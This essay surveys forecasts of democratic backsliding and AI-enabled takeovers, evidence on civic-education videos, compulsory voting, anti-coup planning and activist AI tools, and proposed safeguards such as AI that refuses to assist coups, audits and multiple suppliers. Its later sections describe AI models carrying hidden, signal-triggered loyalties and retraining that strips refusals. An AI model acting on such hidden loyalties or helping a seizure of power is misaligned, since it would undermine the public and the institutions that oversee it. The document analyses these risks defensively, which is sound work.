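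The experts who rated American democracy lowest also made the most pessimistic forecasts. Any index that relies on expert ratings, including V-Dem's, could therefore show a country declining only because the experts had become more pessimistic. This is somewhat less of a concern where the raters know the country well, since specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic.

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, without betting money. *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how the site combines forecasts on 153 questions about American democracy into an index. The expected level of threat for 2027 and 2028 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and later settled at 39%. The 39% figure is an average over many separate events, not the probability of a dictatorship. With 39 equally weighted indicators, a rise in the chance of a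 cancelled election from 1% to 40% would move the index by only one point.

Such forecasts vary greatly with wording. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* (2025) lists several from 8 October 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030, but only a 3% chance that Trump would be in power beyond 2028. Traders on Manifold, a play-money market, gave a 48% chance that his second term would end democracy "as we know it". A former top trader there objected that such questions depend on what their writers decide to count.

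Markets that use real money are also slow to correct prices that overstate small probabilities. If a contract on a takeover in four years' time trades at 5 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 1 cent, she must tie up 95 cents to earn 5, a return of about 1.3% a year. She can often earn more in a savings account, so the price stays too high, which makes unlikely disasters look more likely than they are. *Prediction Markets Are Structurally Inaccurate When Forecasting Democratic Decline* argues that markets are too complacent, because the median of nine forecasts moved by 3 points while experts' ratings of American democracy fell by 14. Those changes are not directly comparable, because the ratings are scores out of 100 rather than probabilities.

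### Forecasts about AI and power

The closest thing to a forecast of an AI-enabled takeover comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which surveyed AI experts in May and June. It asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Only China and Russia are now, and the median expert expected little change. But if AI could match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would.

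If the eight democracies faced equal and independent risks, a 25% chance that at least two become authoritarian by 2040 would imply about a 12% chance for each, or a little under 1% a year. The chance of at least three would then be about 6%, close to the experts' figure. Real risks would not be independent, since the same technology would reach all eight countries at about the same time. A country might also become authoritarian the way Hungary did under Orbán, with AI playing little part.

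Other forecasts are less directly relevant. *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) is a question on Metaculus, where AGI means AI that can do most things people can. In late 2025, 59 forecasters put the chance at 6%, but a company could help a president seize power without having an army of its own. CFR (2026), an American foreign-policy institute, surveyed 350 experts, and 75% expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over the state by 2035, though that could mean only that governments listen to them more.

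### Takeovers without precedent

The LSE models would rate a country as very safe if its army had never meddled in politics, its elections were fair, and it had had no coup in living memory. If its government replaced half its soldiers with robots that obeyed the president personally, the military's influence in government and the record of past coups would stay the same. The dangers that Davidson and colleagues describe extend to established democracies, which models of past coups rate as least at risk.

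More historical data would not solve this problem. V-Dem trained its system on more than 7,000 country-years. If an event has never occurred in 7,000 trials, a statistical rule of thumb puts its probability below 3 in 7,000, or about 0.04%. But the rule holds only if conditions stay the same, and AI could not do the work of an army or a civil service in any of those years.

Some takeovers, such as the gradual one that Hadshar described to Qureshi, might produce no distinct events to count. A researcher who codes events needs a date on which something happened, and the Barcelona system needs news coverage. A ministry that replaces its clerks over ten years may provide neither. V-Dem's experts might not lower their ratings while elections continued and courts stayed open.

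Analysts could instead track the conditions that would make such a takeover possible, such as whom military AI obeys and how many people must agree before a government can use force. They would then have to guess how common takeovers are under those conditions, and their forecast would depend largely on that guess. If the same alarm went off, which catches 80% of cases and gives false alarms in 10% of the rest, an estimated yearly risk of 0.2% would rise to 1.6%, while an estimate of 10% would rise to 47%.

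## Measures to keep citizens able and willing to resist

A country can prepare for a takeover without knowing how likely one is. The right preparation depends on which of the five steps of resistance is weakest. For example, civics lessons may help people recognise an unlawful decree, but they won't make the decree harder to enforce if robots have replaced soldiers.

| Measure | Step it mainly strengthens | Evidence so far |
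|---|---|---|
| **Civic-education videos** | Judging | Large randomised trials with short follow-ups |
| **Correcting beliefs about opponents** | Judging | A large randomised trial; most effects faded quickly |
| **Compulsory voting** | Acting, at elections only | Strong for turnout, weak for interest in politics |
| **Citizens' assemblies** | Judging | Mostly individual cases |
| **Advance planning against coups** | Expecting others to act | Historical cases |
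| **Broad coalitions** | Acting and imposing costs | Historical comparisons |
| **AI tools for movements** | Noticing and acting | Examples and proposals |
| **AI that refuses to help a takeover** | Imposing costs | No test in a real takeover |
| **Audits, disclosure, several suppliers** | Noticing and imposing costs | Mostly argument |

### Three-minute lessons in democracy

Steven Finkel, Anja Neundorf and Ericka Rascón Ramírez tested whether online videos could strengthen young people's commitment to democracy in Tunisia, then still a new democracy. Some of the videos described what democracy could do for ordinary people, according to the trial's registration, *Learning Democracy* (Abbarno and colleagues, 2019). The videos strengthened the democratic values of the roughly 2,000 young adults who took part and their belief that they could influence politics, and made them more likely to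 say they would register to vote and get involved in campaigns (*Can online civic education strengthen democratic values?*, 2023). Registering and campaigning were only stated intentions, though, and in 2021 most Tunisians seem to have approved when President Kais Saied suspended parliament.

In 2023 a larger team that included the same three researchers ran a similar experiment in 33 countries, recruiting participants through ads on Facebook and Instagram. Each participant watched a three-minute video on one of four subjects: civil rights, the courts and parliaments that restrain leaders, the economic and social benefits of democracy, or, for the comparison group, space exploration. The University of Glasgow's *Promoting Democratic Citizenship Online* reports that the democracy videos raised the share of people who rejected every form of authoritarian rule by 14%, and the share who intended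 to take part in politics outside elections by 6%. The videos about rights and institutions worked better than the one about prosperity. In Turkey, where the team contacted participants again, the effect was still detectable almost two weeks later.

Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Reclaiming democracy through online civic education* found that the videos worked particularly well among young people and those with little interest in politics. But of the roughly 10.7 million people who saw the advertisements, only 62,518, or 0.6%, clicked and received a video. About a third of those did not answer all the main questions, and the rest were somewhat more educated and more interested in politics than the population. A short video can evidently influence an apathetic person who watches it, but most apathetic people will probably scroll past the advertisement.

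UNU-WIDER's *The Impact of Civic Education Programmes on Political Participation* concludes that older civic-education programmes, which mostly brought people together in person, can have fairly lasting effects on political knowledge, confidence and participation, but are much less likely to change deeper values such as tolerance. This is a reason to doubt that three minutes of video changes those values for long.

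The best evidence on behaviour comes from Turkey's 2023 election. Researchers randomly divided 820 districts outside the biggest cities into two groups, and in one group they helped Vote & Beyond, a Turkish election-monitoring organisation, advertise for volunteers. Two weeks of advertisements increased volunteer sign-ups by more than 20%. Signing up is easier than spending a day watching a ballot box, but it gave the organisation a way to reach people who had offered to help.

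### Putting democracy before party

Voters who recognise an abuse may still forgive it if their own party is responsible. *Choosing Democracy Over Party?* (Eroglu, Finkel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the videos reduced this tendency by describing two imaginary candidates to participants in the 33 countries. One belonged to the participant's favourite party and had violated a democratic norm, while the other belonged to a party the participant liked less and had upheld it. Participants rated their preference from 0 (certain to vote for the first) to 10 (certain to vote for the second).

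Each extra point of polarisation lowered this rating by 0.36 in the comparison group and by 0.28 among people who had watched a democracy video, a 22% smaller effect. For the most polarised participants, the video moved the rating by only 0.37 points, which would change few votes outside a close election. The effect was larger in polarised countries and in those that were not clearly democratic.

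The videos also made people slightly more polarised. Viewers grew fonder of parties that respect democratic norms, which widened the gap between their feelings towards those parties and the rest. Eroglu and colleagues consider this healthy, and they may be right where one party is dismantling democracy. But these viewers may later find it harder to punish the party they have come to like.

The Strengthening Democracy Challenge tested a wider range of ideas in the United States. Its organisers received 252 proposals from academics and activists and chose 25. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, tried them on 32,059 Republicans and Democrats and measured each attitude on a scale from 0 to 100:

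| Attitude | Treatments that reduced it | Largest reduction | Average effect left after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hostility to the other party** | 23 | 10.5 points | 32% |
| **Support for undemocratic practices** | 6 | 5.8 points | 7% |
| **Support for partisan violence** | 5 | 2.8 points | 53% |

The most effective treatment against undemocratic practices gave people survey results showing that their opponents supported such practices less than the participants had thought. Its 5.8-point effect would have shrunk to 0.4 points within two weeks if it faded at the average rate. The researchers did not expect a single online session to have a lasting effect and wanted mainly to learn which approaches were worth developing.

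Three of the treatments that reduced hostility toward political opponents increased support for undemocratic practices. But treatments that reduced hostility also tended to make people less willing to support undemocratic candidates, so friendlier relations between the parties may still help at elections.

One treatment warned participants by showing unrest and repression in countries such as Venezuela and Russia, followed by the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but increased support for partisan violence by 2.3, mainly among the most conservative Republicans. In Turkey, a video about the freedoms people enjoy in a democracy worked better than one about what they lose under autocracy. The share of viewers who rated Turkey as fairly democratic fell by 16%, although the video never mentioned the country. Neither experiment measured resignation,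 but both suggest that frightening people is a risky way to engage them.

### Compulsory votes and citizens' assemblies

The most direct way to raise turnout is to require people to vote. Australia did so in 1924, and turnout rose from about 59% in 1922 to 91% in 1925. But requiring people to vote does not necessarily make them interested in politics. In Quebec's 2007 election, Peter Loewen, Henry Milner and Bruce Hicks offered students money that some of them would lose if they did not vote. The students who had to vote to keep the money learned little or nothing more about politics than the others.

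In the imaginary electorate of 100, a candidate who had promised to defy the courts won by 41 votes to 39 when the 20 moderates stayed at home. Suppose the law makes the moderates vote. If they have noticed his promise and split 15 to 5 against him, he loses by 54 to 46. If they have paid no attention and split evenly, he wins by 51 to 49. Compulsory voting therefore helps only if something else has led people to notice and judge the abuse. It also does nothing against a coup, which happens between elections.

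A citizens' assembly is a small group of people, chosen largely at random, who study a question and make recommendations. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, and the next year about 66% of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban. Random selection brings in people who would never attend a political meeting, but everyone else can benefit only if they hear about the assembly's conclusions and trust them.

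A citizens' assembly would be too slow to judge a decree like Yoon's. It could be more useful for questions that few voters have considered and that allow time for study, such as whose orders military robots should obey. But governments usually decide whether to convene an assembly and whether to follow its advice, so a leader who wants those robots to obey him alone is unlikely to convene one.

### A plan for the first night

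Governments spend heavily to prepare for foreign invasion but almost nothing to prepare citizens for a coup. Sharp and Jenkins argue in *The Anti-Coup* that this is a mistake, since many people who oppose a coup submit only because they do not know what else to do. They propose that a country plan how to deny the plotters legitimacy and cooperation. Broadcasters would plan how to keep honest news on the air, transport workers would plan how to obstruct the plotters, and civil servants would decide which orders to refuse. Legislation could give officials and police specific duties if a coup occurs.

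A public plan for resisting a coup mainly strengthens people's expectation that others will act. Suppose everyone in a town has known for years that if soldiers close parliament, people will meet in the square at six o'clock. Each person then knows where to go and has a reason to expect others to be there. The plan has to be public for this to work, so plotters could also learn of it and occupy the square first.

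Publicizing a resistance plan may also deter plotters. Sharp and Jenkins stress that deterrence depends on a real ability to resist, and that it may fail even then.

Most of the evidence for advance planning comes from historical cases. The Oxford International Encyclopedia of Peace (2010) attributes the rarity of vigorous resistance largely to a lack of planning, but the people who resisted in Berlin, Moscow and Seoul largely improvised. The German strikers relied on strong unions that existed for other reasons. A plan might therefore add little in a country with active unions and churches, and might have nobody to carry it out in a country without them.

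Laws alone do not make citizens able and willing to resist. Thailand's 1997 constitution gave every citizen the right to peacefully resist an unconstitutional seizure of power. Sharp and Jenkins welcomed this provision but warned that it needed further laws and practical preparation. In 2006 the army took power and abolished the constitution, and many Thais approved of the coup.

Sharp and Jenkins therefore want people of differing political opinions to help develop the plan. People who dislike the government could still take part, as long as they agreed that whatever the plotters imposed would probably be worse. Agreement is much easier to reach before a crisis. Once a president has declared an emergency, his supporters will regard any plan to resist him as the opposition's, so it would help if all the parties had already agreed that closing parliament or cancelling an election would trigger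 the plan.

Sharp and Jenkins recommend concentrating resistance on the most important points if a coup survives the first weeks, because a society cannot stop work indefinitely. Teachers could refuse to teach propaganda, for example, and police could fail to find the people they were sent to arrest.

### What a coalition has to settle

Chenoweth (2025) explains in *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* that successful movements make repression backfire and vary their tactics, in addition to achieving the broad participation and defections that Cebul stresses. Defections can be very quiet, as in Serbia in 2000, when police officers pretended not to hear an order to fire on demonstrators. Governments have since learned from such cases, and they teach recruits that protesters are foreign agents, pay off insiders, use plain-clothes forces, and stir up divisions within movements.

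Parties and movements find it hard to work together because a party needs votes from people who dislike marches, while a movement depends on activists who often distrust politicians. They can more easily agree on a short list of aims, such as independent courts and a fair election, than on a full programme. Graham and Svolik's formula implies that they also need a candidate whose policies are close enough to the ruler's for the ruler's supporters to switch, but such a candidate may disappoint the activists who knock on doors.

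A coalition also has to decide what to promise officials who change sides. Cebul calls this the "accountability-defections dilemma", according to the Ash Center's *AI for Democracy Movements*. A police commander who expects prison will probably stay loyal to the ruler, but giving him amnesty may outrage the people his officers beat. One partial answer is leniency for officials who refuse an unlawful order in time, but the coalition needs to announce this offer before the order comes.

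### AI on the activists' side

Erica Chenoweth, who admits to knowing very little about AI, thinks democracy movements must not leave it to governments. AI could help them work out who supports a ruler and why, write leaflets, prepare legal documents and test a plan before anyone takes to the streets. In Russia in 2018, a group used an algorithm to search footage from polling-station cameras and found hundreds of cases in which people seemed to stuff ballot boxes. That helped people notice the fraud, but the government responsible stayed in power.

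CANVAS, an organisation that trains activists, describes other uses in *Closing the Gap*. After Venezuela's disputed election in July 2024, AI-generated news presenters drew attention to the country's worsening situation. Other groups use AI to sort through evidence of human rights abuses. But CANVAS does not always distinguish AI from ordinary security software, such as the messaging app Signal, which protects activists through encryption that works without AI.

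These tools can also endanger activists. If an organiser uploads a list of members to a commercial chatbot, the company may keep a record that the police can demand or steal. A chatbot may give confident but wrong legal advice to someone who is about to be arrested. CANVAS found that 97% of the activists and partners it surveyed wanted to learn more about using AI. It says that training often arrives a year or more after a new technology.

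Chenoweth also suggests using AI to spot unusual activity that might threaten a movement's security. Suppose a movement of 10,000 people contains 50 informers, and a tool flags 90% of informers and 2% of everyone else. It will flag 45 informers and 199 loyal members, so about four out of five people under suspicion will be innocent. Suspicion of so many loyal members could divide the movement, which would help a government trying to weaken it.

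Researchers and activists met at the Ash Center in December 2025 to discuss such problems. They called for a code of conduct for movements that use AI, a research agenda, and closer ties with technologists. All three are sensible, but so far there is little evidence that AI has made any movement more likely to win.

### Machines that refuse

The measures described so far would help little if a ruler no longer needed people. Davidson and colleagues therefore want AI to be able to refuse to help with coups, as soldiers and officials can. They recommend that developers put rules against this help in the documents that set out how their models should behave and in their contracts with governments.

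In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asks its AI model, Claude, to see itself as one of the "many hands" that a takeover requires, and to refuse to take part. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to courts, elections and a free press, and whether those involved are acting openly. The refusal also covers requests from "Anthropic itself", a line quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (California Law Review). Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control of society is among the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it.

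OpenAI's approach is broader. Its *Model Spec* (2025) lists red lines for the use of its models, including mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation and eroding participation in civic processes. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company also objects to control of AI being "concentrated in the hands of a few". This objection describes what OpenAI wants for the world, and it gives a model less guidance than a rule about what to do when a president asks for help closing parliament.

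AI systems that refuse orders would strengthen the last step of resistance, because the ruler would again need helpers who might refuse. But unlike soldiers, copies of the same model will mostly make the same choice. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 10% chance of refusing an order, about 100 will refuse, but if 1,000 robots run on one model with a 10% chance of refusing, there is a 90% chance that all of them obey. A company could train its model to refuse far more reliably than soldiers do, but anyone who secretly retrained the model could remove every refusal at once.

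The model would also have to decide what is legitimate, perhaps within minutes and with only the information its user provides. A plotter could claim to be defending the country's constitution. If the model refused too readily, it could obstruct a lawful government during a real emergency. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the document leaves it very unclear how Claude should act if those in charge of it are illegitimate.

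Companies can also rewrite these documents. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that it is too early to make Anthropic's constitution difficult to amend, but notes that it does not specify who must approve changes. The law and national security website Lawfare objects to the word "constitution" because a real one limits rulers to protect the people they govern. Anthropic's document also applies to its general-access models and allows for specialised models that do not fully fit it. A model built for an army could well be specialised, so its contract may matter more than the published rules.

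### Audits, suppliers and shared access

A rule against helping with coups offers no protection if the AI only appears to follow it. Researchers have already built experimental models that behave normally until a particular signal sets off hidden behaviour. Davidson and colleagues want independent experts to search for secret loyalties by examining the model, its training data and its training code. They also want security strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from tampering with the model.

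Several audits are better than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose each auditor has a 70% chance of finding a secret loyalty. Three auditors with independent methods would all miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If all three rely on the same test supplied by the company, they could all miss it up to 30% of the time.

Governments could also buy military AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of being secretly loyal to a plotter. An army with one supplier has a 5% chance of losing all its robots to the plotter. With four equal suppliers, the chance that he controls at least half the robots is only 1.4%, but the chance that he controls at least a quarter rises to 18.5%. A quarter may be enough, because small forces have carried out coups while the rest of the army stayed out. Having several suppliers is therefore safer only if the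 other robots or human soldiers would resist. Davidson and colleagues also propose that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to disclose what their models can do and how they are using their computing power. Disclosure would help people notice a danger before it became a takeover. A legislature could ask, for example, why a company had devoted a third of its chips to a project it would not describe. But legislators need technical staff to understand the answer, so Davidson and colleagues want more expertise in parliaments as well as in ministries.

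Sharing access means giving several independent groups the use of the most capable AI systems, so that a president's advisers do not have far better AI than the legislators and courts that check them. However, each additional user might misuse or leak a system capable of designing weapons. Limiting access to a few dozen vetted institutions would reduce that danger, but someone would have to choose them, and a president would want to control that choice.

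### Who defends the safeguards?

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power, but they think some would survive because no one person could remove them. A company whose contract terms are built into its software can keep enforcing them even if a minister objects, and a legislature can keep asking questions. They also hope leaders will support the rules now, while nobody knows who would benefit from a takeover.

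Rules reduce how much the public has to watch. Competent auditors, for example, can check a model for secret loyalties, which few citizens could find themselves. But somebody has to object when a leader dismisses the auditors. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a leader tries to abolish a safeguard. If nobody defends it, its chance of lasting twenty years is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If its defenders defeat four out of five attempts, the yearly risk of losing it falls to 2%, and its chance of lasting twenty years rises to about 67%.

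Those defenders could be a small number of engineers, judges, legislators and journalists, so the safeguards do not require most citizens to study AI. But legislators are more likely to defend a safeguard if some voters would punish them for giving it up. A safeguard is politically easy to remove when the public is apathetic, or when the public is polarised and the leader's supporters come to see the auditors as agents of the other party.

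The law could require a public vote in parliament and a 90-day wait before anyone changed whose orders military AI obeys. This would make such a change easier to notice. A leader with enough votes could still make it, but opponents would know the date and have three months to organise and protest outside parliament, while the army still included human soldiers who could refuse orders to disperse them.
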